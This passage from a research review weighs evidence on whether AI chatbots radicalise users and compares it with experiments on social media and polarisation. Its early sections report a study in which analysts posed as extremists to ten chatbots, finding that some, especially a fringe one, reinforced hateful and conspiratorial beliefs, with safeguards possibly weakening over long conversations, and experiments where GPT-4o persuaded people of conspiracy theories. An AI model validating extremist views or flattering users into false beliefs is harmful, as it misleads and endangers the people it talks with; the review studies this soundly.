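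The evidence for these ideas is uneven. Chail's relationship with Sarai is an example of emotional attachment. Chatbots instructed to validate people can make political views more extreme, but the experiments described earlier found no such effect from chatbots without those instructions. Privacy may explain why nobody intervenes, but not why a belief changes, and people can also read extremist websites in private. People may plausibly feel that they formed the beliefs themselves, since participants in the same experiments tended to regard validating chatbots as unbiased, but none of those participants was adopting an extremist ideology.

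Varga acknowledges that the cases do not prove a single causal pathway. Varga considers Tumbler Ridge the clearest example, but it depends on allegations that no court has tested. Varga has also developed a product that monitors people's conversations with AI, and so has a commercial interest in the problem.

### Analysts posing as extremists

Testing whether a chatbot will go along with an extremist is easier than testing whether it can turn someone into one. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) reports a test of the first kind, done for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, an organisation that studies extremism. Two analysts talked to ten chatbots about antisemitism, misogyny and anti-migrant hate. For each subject, they played a curious person with a grievance, a committed believer, and a believer who wanted to act.

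Each conversation began with two standard prompts. The analysts then used a list of follow-up questions or wrote their own, up to ten prompts per conversation. This produced 180 conversations and about 1,800 replies. The analysts scored each reply from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk), depending on how far it challenged or reinforced harmful beliefs.

| Chatbots | Average risk score | Replies scoring 4 or more |
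|---|---|---|
| Six mainstream general-purpose chatbots | 1.5 | 21 of about 1,080 (1.9%) |
| Three mainstream companions | 2.0 | 33 of about 540 (6.1%) |
| Arya, from the fringe social network Gab | 4.2 | 162 of 180 (90%) |

The companions tended to challenge users less than general-purpose chatbots did. The difference was largest for antisemitism, where the companions averaged 2.2 against 1.4, and smaller for anti-migrant hate (2.1 against 1.7) and misogyny (1.9 against 1.7). Some of the published averages are slightly inconsistent, so a difference of a tenth of a point means little.

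The particular product mattered more than the type of chatbot. One companion, Nomi, produced 22 of the 33 high-risk companion replies. Another, Character.ai, had a lower average score than Google's general-purpose Gemini (1.6 against 1.9). The study included only three companions, so it can't establish that companionship itself causes the problem.

None of the chatbots encouraged violence, and even Arya argued strongly against it. The most common harm in the high-risk replies was support for conspiracy theories, but 104 of the 121 instances came from Arya. Among the mainstream chatbots, encouraging political action was as common as supporting conspiracy theories. Dukić and colleagues count this encouragement as a harm even when the action is legal, such as joining a protest.

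The average score of the mainstream chatbots rose from 1.6 at the first reply to 2.1 at the tenth. Nomi's rose by 1.5 points, while Claude's did not change. Dukić and colleagues suggest that safeguards may weaken during a long conversation. But the analysts also pressed harder when a chatbot validated harmful ideas or contradicted itself, so tougher questions may explain part of the rise.

A test with a simulated user can show what a chatbot will write, but not how it affects a person. The analysts were playing a part, so no reply could have radicalised them. The test also cannot show how often real users have such conversations, whether they believe the replies, or whether they would have found the same ideas on a website. Dukić and colleagues acknowledge that little data connects such conversations to real-world action, yet they write that Chail's fantasy grew through his conversations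 with Sarai into a belief system that justified assassination. The court's chronology does not support that, because he had formed the plan months before those conversations.

### One user in a million

If chatbots radicalised one user in a million, that would be 1,000 people among a billion users. In an experiment with 3,000 participants, the expected number of cases would be 0.003, so researchers would almost certainly find none.

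A study that found nobody radicalised would be only slightly reassuring. If an effect occurs in none of *n* people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, using the usual 95% standard. For 3,000 people, that is one in 1,000, or up to a million people among a billion users. If the true rate were one in a million, researchers would need about three million participants to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, and they would need ethics approval, which they might not be given.

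Counting attackers who used chatbots does not show whether chatbots helped to radicalise them. If 60% of young men use a chatbot and it has no effect on violence, about 60 of every 100 young male attackers will still have used one. As chatbots become more popular, reporters will find that more attackers used them, even if chatbots never cause an attack.

A comparison group would help. Suppose researchers found heavy chatbot use in 80 of 100 attackers, but in 60 of 100 people of similar age, sex and background. The odds of heavy use would be 4 to 1 among the attackers and 1.5 to 1 among the others, which makes them about 2.7 times as high among the attackers. That would be a reason for concern but not proof, because loneliness might lead people both to chatbots and to extremism.

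To judge an individual case, investigators need complete, dated chat histories that start before the first sign of the belief, along with the person's searches, messages and medical history. Extracts that a company or a plaintiff has selected are not enough. To help show whether AI radicalises people more generally, AI companies could publish how many accounts they flag for violent extremism and how many users they have, and let independent researchers study the conversations under strict privacy rules.

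Researchers could also learn from sudden changes to a chatbot. OpenAI released an unusually sycophantic update in April 2025 and then withdrew it. Comparing users' conversations before, during and after the update might have shown whether more of them moved towards extreme views. Such changes in belief are more common than attacks, so they are easier to measure. Varga recommends following people who show early signs of radicalisation, because most current evidence comes from cases investigated only after an attack.

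### Using AI to argue against conspiracy theories

Chatbots can also weaken false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in a three-round conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, compared with a group that discussed an unrelated subject. The reduction lasted at least two months, which is unusually long for an experiment on persuasion.

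Later experiments suggest that the effect depends more on specific counterarguments than on people's trust in a machine. In 2025, the same three researchers reported that the conversations stopped working when the AI was not allowed to use facts and evidence. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations also worked when people thought they were talking to a human expert.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, describes experiments in which GPT-4o discussed a conspiracy theory with people who were unsure about it. When told to argue for the theory, GPT-4o raised belief about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against it. Telling it to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theory, and a later corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs.

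A 20% fall in belief still leaves many people believing the theory to some degree. The results also may not apply to extremists, because most people who believe a conspiracy theory are not extremists. A committed extremist may refuse to talk to the chatbot, or have friends who reward the belief. Facts may also do little to change the mind of someone who joined a movement to belong somewhere.

*The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE* (Blasiak, 2026) reports that using such conversations to prevent violent extremism remains largely untested. Blasiak's team is still designing tools with prevention practitioners, who all agreed in workshops that a chatbot should help people reach human support, not replace it. Some warned that a person who discovered too late that a counsellor was an AI might never seek help again. Dukić and colleagues also see potential for prevention, because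 Claude consistently challenged their analysts' extremist statements, but the analysts were simulating users, so the study can't show whether Claude would deradicalise or radicalise a real person.

Violence is too rare for a trial to reliably detect either a rise or a fall. A trial designed to test for a fall would have to use a more common outcome, such as whether people contact a support service and stay with it.

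## What experiments on social media found about polarisation

Long before chatbots, people blamed social media for extreme opinions and for hatred between parties. Researchers have tested this claim on tens of thousands of users, in trials lasting from about a week to three months. Most trials on Facebook and Instagram found no change in political attitudes, but two on X found changes. Researchers disagree about whether such trials can settle the question.

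### Echo chambers and filter bubbles

An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly hear views they already hold, often because they chose their friends and sources that way. In a filter bubble, software makes the selection. When users click on posts that match their politics, the feed algorithm shows them more of the same.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) measured how much of what US adults saw on Facebook came from like-minded sources. About 231 million US adults used the site each month in late 2020. A Facebook model estimated each user's politics, and the researchers counted friends, pages and groups as like-minded if they clearly leaned the same way. The median user got 50.4% of what they saw from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources that leaned the other way. Like-minded sources supplied more than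 three-quarters of the feed for 20.6% of users, or about 48 million people.

Those figures classify content by who posted it, not by what it said, so a conservative's holiday photographs count as like-minded content for another conservative. Political posts made up only 6.9% of the median user's feed. Most people on Facebook therefore saw a lot of content from sources on their own side but still saw some from the other. Dubois and Renna (2023), in *Echo Chambers and Filter Bubbles Don’t Reflect Our Media Environment*, advise policymakers to address the underlying causes of online harms instead of building policy around echo chambers or filter bubbles.

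Echo chambers may form even without feed algorithms. *Don't blame the algorithms for online polarization* (Richter, 2025) reports tests with simulated social media users in which echo chambers and extreme voices always emerged. The simulations show that this could happen without a biased algorithm, but not whether it has happened on a real platform.

### Changing the feed on Facebook and Instagram

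The largest set of experiments took place around the 2020 US presidential election. Academics ran them with researchers from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta could not block publication. The lead academics had the final say on the analysis and were not paid for the work.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, that replaced participants' usual Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. Participants spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less abuse and more content from moderate friends. Over three months, the change had no significant effect on their political knowledge, ideological polarisation or affective polarisation.

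Nyhan and colleagues tested the echo-chamber idea more directly, with 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, the feeds of a randomly chosen half ranked all content from like-minded sources lower, which cut its share from 53.7% to 36.2%. Content from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, because more of the freed space went to sources with no clear lean. The researchers found no measurable effect on any of eight measures, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

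The study was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on every measure, and seven of the eight estimates were no larger than 0.03. Nyhan and colleagues also checked 272 combinations of outcome and subgroup, such as people with strong ideologies or little digital experience, and found no significant effect in any of them.

A third experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. Williams reports in *Scapegoating the Algorithm* that these users saw substantially less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, but their attitudes did not measurably change either. UT Austin News' *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023) described the algorithms' influence on what people saw as tremendous.

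In the project's newest paper, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) removed political advertisements from the feeds of a random subset of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users for the six weeks before the election. They detected no effect on polarisation, knowledge, turnout, donations or opinions of the candidates, among either Democrats or Republicans. Most presidential advertisements went to the party's own supporters, and the most common kind was a fundraising appeal. Such advertisements are unlikely to convert opponents, so the result is weaker evidence about campaigns that try to.

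The experiments also left much of the uncivil content in place. When Nyhan and colleagues cut like-minded content by a third, the share of posts that Facebook's software classed as uncivil fell only from 3.15% to 2.81%. If hostile posts divide people more than like-minded ones do, the experiment should have cut hostile posts instead.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, run without X's cooperation, that tested the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off separately. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between "For you", an algorithmic feed that adds posts from accounts they do not follow, and "Following", a chronological feed of accounts they do. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to one or the other and paid them to stay on it for about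 seven weeks.

Before the experiment, 76% of them had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, which created two separate experiments. One tested what happened when some of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed switched the algorithm on, and the other tested what happened when some of the remaining 3,759 switched it off.

| Outcome | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched algorithm on | Effect of switching on (points) | Effect of switching off, in the other group (points) |
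|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The effects were calculated from unrounded figures. All four effects of switching on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off was. Across all the questions on policy and current events combined, switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, which is less than what researchers usually call a small effect.

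The study's most quoted figure, 4.7 points, is again an average shift, not a share of people. Scores on this measure come in thirds, which suggests it counts how many of a person's top three priorities are ones Republicans consider important, such as immigration or crime. If so, the shift amounts to about one changed priority for every seven people (0.047 × 3 = 0.14).

Neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarisation. People moved on particular issues without changing party or coming to dislike the other side more.

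Ideological polarisation may have increased, but the sample was too small to test this reliably. The conservative shift seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. If that pattern is real, the parties' supporters moved further apart on these issues, even though their feelings about each other did not change.

### Why didn't switching off undo the effect?

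The part of the experiment that tested switching off had three times as many people as the part that tested switching on, so a lack of participants can't explain why switching off made no difference. An equal and opposite effect on policy priorities would have been about −4.7 points. The estimate was +0.9, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to +3.

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain this. The algorithm showed users more posts by political activists (27.3% of posts, against 21.5% in the chronological feed) and fewer by news organisations (11.3% against 26.7%). People who switched it on began to follow more accounts run by conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if they returned to a chronological feed. At the end of the study, the researchers looked at what these people would see with the algorithm off. The share of posts by conservative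 accounts was about 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched it on.

That makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it. Nobody in the study had the algorithm switched on and then off again, so the comparison is between two kinds of user. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated, and used X more for news. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for such differences, but the groups may also have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure, such as how much control they wanted over what they read.

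The shift towards conservative positions may also be specific to X in 2023. The algorithm boosted conservative posts more than liberal ones, although liberal posts still outnumbered them in the algorithmic feed by almost two to one. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promotes whatever holds attention, which in this case was more conservative content. The same design could favour the left elsewhere. X has also changed its ranking since 2023.

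### Moving hostile posts up or down

The other well-known experiment on X tested how hostile political posts affect the people who see them, not how the company's algorithm does. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reported it in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, and *Science* published a revised version in 2025. Earlier experiments that showed people more content from the other party had reduced polarisation in one case and increased it in another, so the team looked at the tone of posts instead of their political side.

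For an experiment in the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that could reorder their X feeds as they loaded. A language model scored every political post on eight features, such as contempt for the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of people's feeds.

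The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added extra ones for others. Each group had its own comparison group with an unaltered feed. Co-author Chenyan Jia told Northeastern University that the researchers demoted posts instead of deleting them partly because of concerns about censorship.

People who saw about 91% fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their comparison group, on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. People who saw 23% more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while scrolling, but that effect had gone by the final survey. Most participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

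Piccardi and colleagues equate the 2.1 degrees with three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party, which implies a national trend of about 0.7 degrees a year. The confidence interval for the effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so at that rate the effect could equal anything from about two months to almost six years of change. These figures describe the size of the effect, not how long it lasts. The final survey came the day after the experiment, and Beckwith reports in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes* that it is unknown whether the effects persist.

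Removing nearly all the hostile posts had about the same size of effect as adding a quarter more. If each post did equal harm, removing them should have had the larger effect. Both estimates are imprecise, so the similarity may be due to chance. The two sets of posts also differed, since the added ones all matched the user's own politics and the demoted ones came from both sides.

The two X studies are compatible. Gauthier and colleagues measured the combined effect of everything X's algorithm did, including showing people more entertainment, and found changes in opinions on issues but not in feelings about the parties. Piccardi and colleagues tested one element of the feed and found that it affected those feelings. A feed can contain something that divides people even if switching the whole feed on or off has no measurable effect on how divided they are.

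### Leaving the platform altogether

In a deactivation trial, researchers pay a random group to close their accounts for a while. This tests the effect of the whole platform, including friends' posts, news, arguments and the time it takes up. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024) reports one such trial in France and compares it with three others.

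| Trial | Time off Facebook | Effect of leaving on polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2018 midterm elections | One month | Fell |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina, 2019 | One week | Rose, between ethnic groups |
| United States, 2020 presidential election | Six weeks | Close to zero |
| France, 2022 presidential election | Several weeks | Close to zero |

The 2020 trial, reported in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024), was by far the largest, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. Leaving either platform had almost no effect on affective polarisation, disagreement over issues or belief that the election was legitimate. People who left Facebook may have become slightly less likely to vote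 for Trump, but the result did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

The average effect on polarisation across the four trials is centred on zero. But real effects in opposite directions can also average to zero, and the Bosnian trial gives a reason to suspect this. It ran during the week when the country commemorates the Srebrenica genocide. People who stayed on Facebook may have seen members of other ethnic groups express remorse, while those who left talked mostly to their own group about what the others had done. If so, the effect of leaving Facebook depends on whom people talk to instead.

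The same four trials had much more consistent results on other outcomes. People who left Facebook were slightly happier (by 0.05 standard deviations) and knew slightly less about politics (by 0.09). Because the trials can detect such small changes, their results on polarisation are harder to dismiss as bad measurement.

The people in these trials were unusual in being willing to leave social media. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to the 2020 trial, and fewer than one in 500 ended up in the main analysis. The trial excluded anyone who would not give up Facebook for $150, and Facebook may affect those people most. In France, many participants also seem to have cheated or misunderstood, which would have diluted any effect. Only about 36% of those who had agreed to leave said they never checked their feed.

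### YouTube and the "rabbit hole"

Another fear is that recommendations, most often YouTube's, gradually lead people from ordinary videos to extreme ones. To test this, researchers have to separate what the site suggests from what viewers look for. They can use automated accounts to follow the recommendations, or record how real viewers reach extreme channels, since someone who searched for a channel or already subscribed to it did not need a recommendation to find it.

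According to Gauthier and colleagues, earlier studies of YouTube and Google's search engine found little evidence of filter bubbles. A review led by Ceren Budak, cited by Williams, concluded that most people see little false or inflammatory content online, and that exposure is concentrated in a small fringe who are strongly motivated to find it.

This is good evidence that recommendations do not commonly turn ordinary viewers into extremists. It does not rule out an effect on people who already look for extreme videos, who may watch many more of them because the site keeps offering them. YouTube can change its recommendations at any time, so an audit covers only the version that the researchers tested.

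### Reviews that point the other way

Reviews of the wider research on social media are more worrying than the experiments, which on their own make it look fairly harmless. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a systematic review of almost 500 papers. Many linked social media to greater political participation and knowledge, and at least as many linked it to growing polarisation and the success of populist parties.

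Most of this evidence is correlational, and people with strong political views may spend more time reading about politics online. Some studies address this problem with a natural experiment. Suppose one valley gets fast internet two years before the next because the cable was easier to lay there. If hostility between groups rises first in that valley, the internet is a plausible cause, since the cable's route has nothing to do with politics. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that such studies fairly consistently find that social media increases hate crime and polarisation and lowers trust.

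These studies may not isolate the effect of social media, because fast internet also brings jobs, television and new residents, any of which could affect politics. Results also differ by outcome. On false beliefs, for example, *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* describes small or mixed effects and notes that political misinformation is a tiny part of what people see.

### Why the null results are disputed

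Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that trials of individuals can't measure what social media does to a society. They compare such a trial with an experiment on a power grid. If researchers raise demand at a few substations, the rest of the grid compensates and there is no blackout. If they raise it at enough substations, the whole grid fails, including the substations where demand stayed the same. In both cases the substations with added demand end up the same as those without it, so the researchers would wrongly conclude that demand does not cause blackouts.

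A person with a chronological feed still sees posts that their friends found through the algorithm. Their friends' opinions also stay the same, and continue to influence that person both online and offline.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that changing one person's feed reduces their hostility by *d*, and that people also shift by a fraction *k* of the average change among those they know. In a trial the friends do not change, so researchers measure only *d*. If everybody's feed changed, the total change *x* would be

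x = d + kx, so x = d ÷ (1 − k).

With a direct effect of 0.03 standard deviations, the total effect would be 0.06 if *k* is 0.5 and 0.3 if *k* is 0.9. Nobody knows the true value of *k*. If it is close to zero, the trials are a good guide to the total effect.

Another problem is that most of the trials took something away from people who had used social media for years. If those years had already changed their opinions, taking it away might not reverse the change. The results on X support this criticism, because switching the algorithm on changed opinions and switching it off did not. Nyhan and colleagues chose to reduce like-minded content rather than increase it for ethical reasons, and they accept that increasing it might have done more harm than reducing it did good. However, they found no difference between newer and long-standing Facebook users, which is some evidence against a large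 build-up of effects over the years.

A short trial can even show the opposite of the long-term effect. Smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, so a two-week study would make smoking look beneficial.

The 2020 election may also have been a bad time to look for an effect. Matthew Gentzkow, who worked on both American deactivation trials, suggests in SIEPR's *Facebook went away. Political divides didn't budge* that people are already so aware of the issues in a presidential election that Facebook adds little. That could explain why leaving Facebook reduced polarisation before the 2018 midterms but not in 2020. The French trial also took place during a presidential election and its result fits the same pattern, though four trials are too few to confirm it.

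Any trial of individuals, even a long one in a quiet year, would miss some effects, because it compares users with one another and cannot detect a change that affects them all equally. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a study that measured a 23% rise in incivility among US politicians on Twitter and attributed it partly to the approval their rude tweets received. If Twitter made politicians ruder, everyone who follows the news has been exposed to the result, including people who have never had an account.

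These arguments show that the trials don't rule out a large effect on society, but they are not evidence of one. They also apply to the trials that did find an effect, since nobody can estimate the effect on society by simply multiplying Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1 degrees by the number of people on X. Bak-Coleman and colleagues would rather assign whole networks of friends to the same condition, and combine experiments with observation and models of how opinions spread.

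### Scaling the estimates up

In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Tom Cunningham, an economist who worked at Facebook and Twitter, starts from the finding that altering Facebook's feed changed affective polarisation by less than 0.03 standard deviations. That effect seems trivial next to the growth in affective polarisation in the United States over the past 40 years, which is about 1.1 standard deviations.

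But the experiments cut the average person's exposure to political content on Facebook by only about 15%, for six weeks, and did not change what their friends and family saw. If effects grow in proportion to exposure, removing all of it would have about 6.7 times the effect (1 ÷ 0.15). Cunningham guesses that the total effect of social media is 10 or 20 times what the experiments would measure, after allowing roughly for friends, longer use and other platforms.

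Multiplying 0.03 by 20 gives 0.6 standard deviations, or 55% of the growth in polarisation over 40 years. Cunningham writes that the experiments are consistent with social media being responsible for all of that growth, but on these figures that would take a multiplier of about 37. The 0.03 is also an upper limit, and the true effect in the experiments could be 0.01 or zero. The result of 0.6 is therefore an effect the experiments can't rule out, rather than an estimate of what social media has done.

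The null results and the positive one look closer together when compared with the same figures. Polarisation grew by 1.1 standard deviations in 40 years, or about 0.03 a year, so the smallest effect Meta's experiments could detect would equal about a year of national change. Piccardi and colleagues reported an effect equal to three years of change, on a slightly different measure, after removing nearly all the hostile posts.

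### Polarisation without social media

Cunningham doubts that social media accounts for most of the growth in polarisation, for reasons unrelated to the experiments. Polarisation in the United States had been rising for 20 years before social media arrived, and much of the growth since 2014 has been among people without internet access. Cable television and talk radio also spread a lot of partisan argument.

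Williams makes a similar case. He traces the rise to the parties' realignment over civil rights, which gradually aligned Americans' party loyalties with their race, religion and region. He also points to the partisan broadcasting that grew after 1987, when the government stopped requiring broadcasters to treat controversial subjects fairly. He cites two studies led by the economist Levi Boxell. One found that between 1996 and 2016 polarisation rose most among older Americans, who were the least likely to use social media. The other followed affective polarisation in 12 wealthy countries over four decades and found that it rose most in the United States but fell in half of the countries, including during the years when social media spread.

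The hardest fact for critics of social media to explain is that polarisation in America was rising before social media arrived. Social media therefore can't have started the trend, though it could have sped it up later. The evidence on older people is weaker than it looks, because social media can reach them indirectly through cable news, which covers what politicians and journalists fight over on X. Polarisation has fallen in other countries, so social media does not divide every society that adopts it. But it might still divide those where two parties already dislike each other, and polarisation in the other countries might have fallen further without it. Williams concludes, with moderately strong confidence, that social media is not the main cause of America's divisions, but accepts that it may have made some of them worse.

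## Comparing AI chatbots with social media

Many commentators expect chatbots to either repeat or repair the harm they blame on social media. To compare how the two affect people, we first need to know how often people discuss politics with chatbots.

### How much politics do people bring to chatbots?

*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) analysed 4.30 million conversations from 2023 to 2025, mostly with ChatGPT. Only 3.9% contained anything political, even under a broad definition that included asking for help with a government form. AI models classified what the users wrote, and Zu checked a sample of 3,000 messages by hand.

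Most of those users wanted practical help. About 65% of the political messages asked for information or an explanation, 13% for help with writing, and 12% for work on a document, such as a summary or translation. Only 9% expressed an opinion or made an argument. In WildChat, the largest of the three collections Zu used, 3.3% of conversations were political. Users stated their own position in 8.2% of those, or about one in 370 of all WildChat conversations.

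The people in these collections are not a representative sample. WildChat users had agreed to have their conversations released, which may have discouraged personal remarks. The smallest collection consists of conversations that users chose to share publicly, and 18.7% of them were political.

Zu compares these figures with Facebook, where Meta said political content made up about 6% of what US users saw in 2020 and later less than 3%. Similar percentages can mean different amounts of political content, because Facebook's are shares of posts and the chatbot figures are shares of conversations. At 6%, someone who scrolls past 200 posts a day sees 12 political ones, while at 3.9%, someone who has five chatbot conversations a day has a political one about every five days.

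Major events can make these conversations more partisan. Zu compared messages sent just before and just after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump. Among US users, the share of conversations that were political rose by 3.9 percentage points. Within those political conversations, users took a position more often (up 8.5 points) and used emotionally charged language more often (up 6.4 points), and the positions they expressed became more extreme. Outside the United States, politics came up slightly more often, but users did not clearly become more opinionated or emotional.

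This doesn't show that chatbots made anyone more extreme, because Zu analysed only what users wrote. The people who felt most strongly about the result may have been the most likely to start a conversation about it.

### Surveys of political use

Surveys also find that far more people get political information from social media than from chatbots. *Where Americans get and trust political information* (Shin, 2026) reports a survey of 2,954 Americans in October 2025. More than seven in ten had got political information from social media in the past week, compared with about two in ten from chatbots. Among people aged 18 to 29, the figures were 89% and 27%. Only roughly 7% of all Americans, or a third of those who had got political information from a chatbot, said they had used one to look for it. The other two-thirds presumably came across it while doing something else.

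Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a survey of 1,892 registered US voters in May 2026. 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 53% for social media and 62% for Google Search. Google now puts AI summaries above many search results, so some voters who don't use chatbots will still read political answers written by AI.

These figures will soon be out of date because AI use is growing quickly. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that the share of people who use AI to get information each week rose from 11% to 24% in a year.

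For now, the difference in reach between social media and chatbots matters a great deal. If social media gives political information to 70% of people and chatbots give it to 20%, chatbots would need 3.5 times (70 ÷ 20) the effect on each user to have the same average effect across the population.

Americans are also wary of what chatbots tell them about politics. In Shin's survey, 12% trusted political information from chatbots at least most of the time, compared with 20% for social media and 37% for traditional media. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, 58% of respondents from 70 countries trusted chatbots more than their elected representatives. Both findings can be true, because people can trust chatbots more than politicians without trusting chatbots much.

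### Chatbots against search engines

The best evidence on what people learn about politics from chatbots is a British study by Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. They first surveyed 2,499 adults after the July 2024 general election, and estimate that up to 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for political information relevant to their vote. When asked to pick their sources of political information, 9% of respondents picked chatbots and 36% picked social media.

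The researchers then ran an experiment in which 1,147 people looked into two of four subjects: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral, and the others used a search engine. Both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less, by almost the same amount. The chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with about 20 for the search engine users.

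The experiment found similar results for the chatbot and search groups, but it doesn't prove that the two tools work equally well. On the researchers' scale, looking into a subject improved people's beliefs by 0.26, and the chatbot's advantage over search was 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The chatbot could therefore be anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective. The interval covers every difference the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible, but it also includes larger ones.

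Looking into a subject also made people agree more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones, whichever tool they used. Someone who tested only the chatbot might have blamed its slant for a shift that a search engine also produced.

In a second experiment, with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to be sycophantic or persuasive made no detectable difference to what people believed. This is surprising, because similar instructions changed political views in experiments by Rathje and colleagues and by Hackenburg and colleagues. People checking facts about a subject may pay less attention to a chatbot's opinion of it, which may explain the difference. This experiment and the first one support using a chatbot as an alternative to a search engine, but they don't compare chatbots or search engines with social media feeds.

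### Where the two technologies differ

Social media posts have an audience, while most conversations with a chatbot are private. People who attack their opponents in public can gain followers and status, which Asia Times describes as a form of entrepreneurship. Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, write that users who get likes and shares for posting outrage learn to post more of it. A chatbot offers no such rewards. In Zu's data, 25% of the political messages in publicly shared conversations expressed opinions or arguments, compared with 9% overall, although this may be because people prefer to share their more opinionated conversations. A drawback of privacy is that no third person can point out when the chatbot is wrong.

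Social media feeds show political posts to people who came to see a friend's holiday photographs. A chatbot usually discusses politics only when a user asks about it, so it is less likely to reach people who aren't interested. But people who do ask give the answer more attention than they would a passing post, and they may see only one account of the subject.

Chatbots and social media also differ in who supplies the content. A social media company mostly chooses which of other people's posts to show, while a chatbot company can change what every user reads by changing one model or one set of instructions.

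Social media companies earn most of their money from advertising, which gives them a reason to keep people scrolling. Chatbot companies also sell subscriptions, and a customer who pays for reliable answers may leave if the answers are wrong. But this difference is shrinking. According to Brady and Finkel, OpenAI started showing advertisements to ChatGPT's non-paying users in early 2026, and within six weeks the advertisements were earning money at a rate of more than $100 million a year.

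OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Brady and Finkel reply that harm can occur even if no advertiser influences an answer, because a company that earns money from attention will gradually favour whatever keeps people talking, which may include flattery. They point out that Facebook's feed was chronological until the company began ranking it by engagement in 2009. The comparison is a good reason to keep testing chatbots, but it doesn't prove that they will change as Facebook did. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, users rated an extra-supportive chatbot slightly less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

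Effects on social media can spread through networks of friends, so Bak-Coleman and colleagues doubt that trials of individuals can measure them. Trials of chatbots mostly avoid this problem, because the answer one person gets doesn't depend on which chatbot their friends use. A trial that gives some people a chatbot should therefore measure its direct effect fairly well, but it would miss the effects of people repeating the chatbot's answers to others.

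Finally, a few models serve hundreds of millions of people. On social media, two neighbours can see quite different sets of facts. If both ask the same chatbot, they may at least start from the same account, but both will also get any mistake in it. American television news was similar in the 1960s, when three networks dominated and relied heavily on official sources. Viewers agreed on many basic facts, but for years they also heard an official account of the Vietnam War that was too optimistic.

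### The case that chatbots moderate opinion

John Burn-Murdoch made the most widely discussed case for optimism in the Financial Times in March 2026. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) reproduces the passage in which he divides media into two kinds. The printing press and TikTok let more people publish and amplified radical voices, while radio and television favoured elites and experts because they were expensive to run. He expects chatbots to resemble radio and television.

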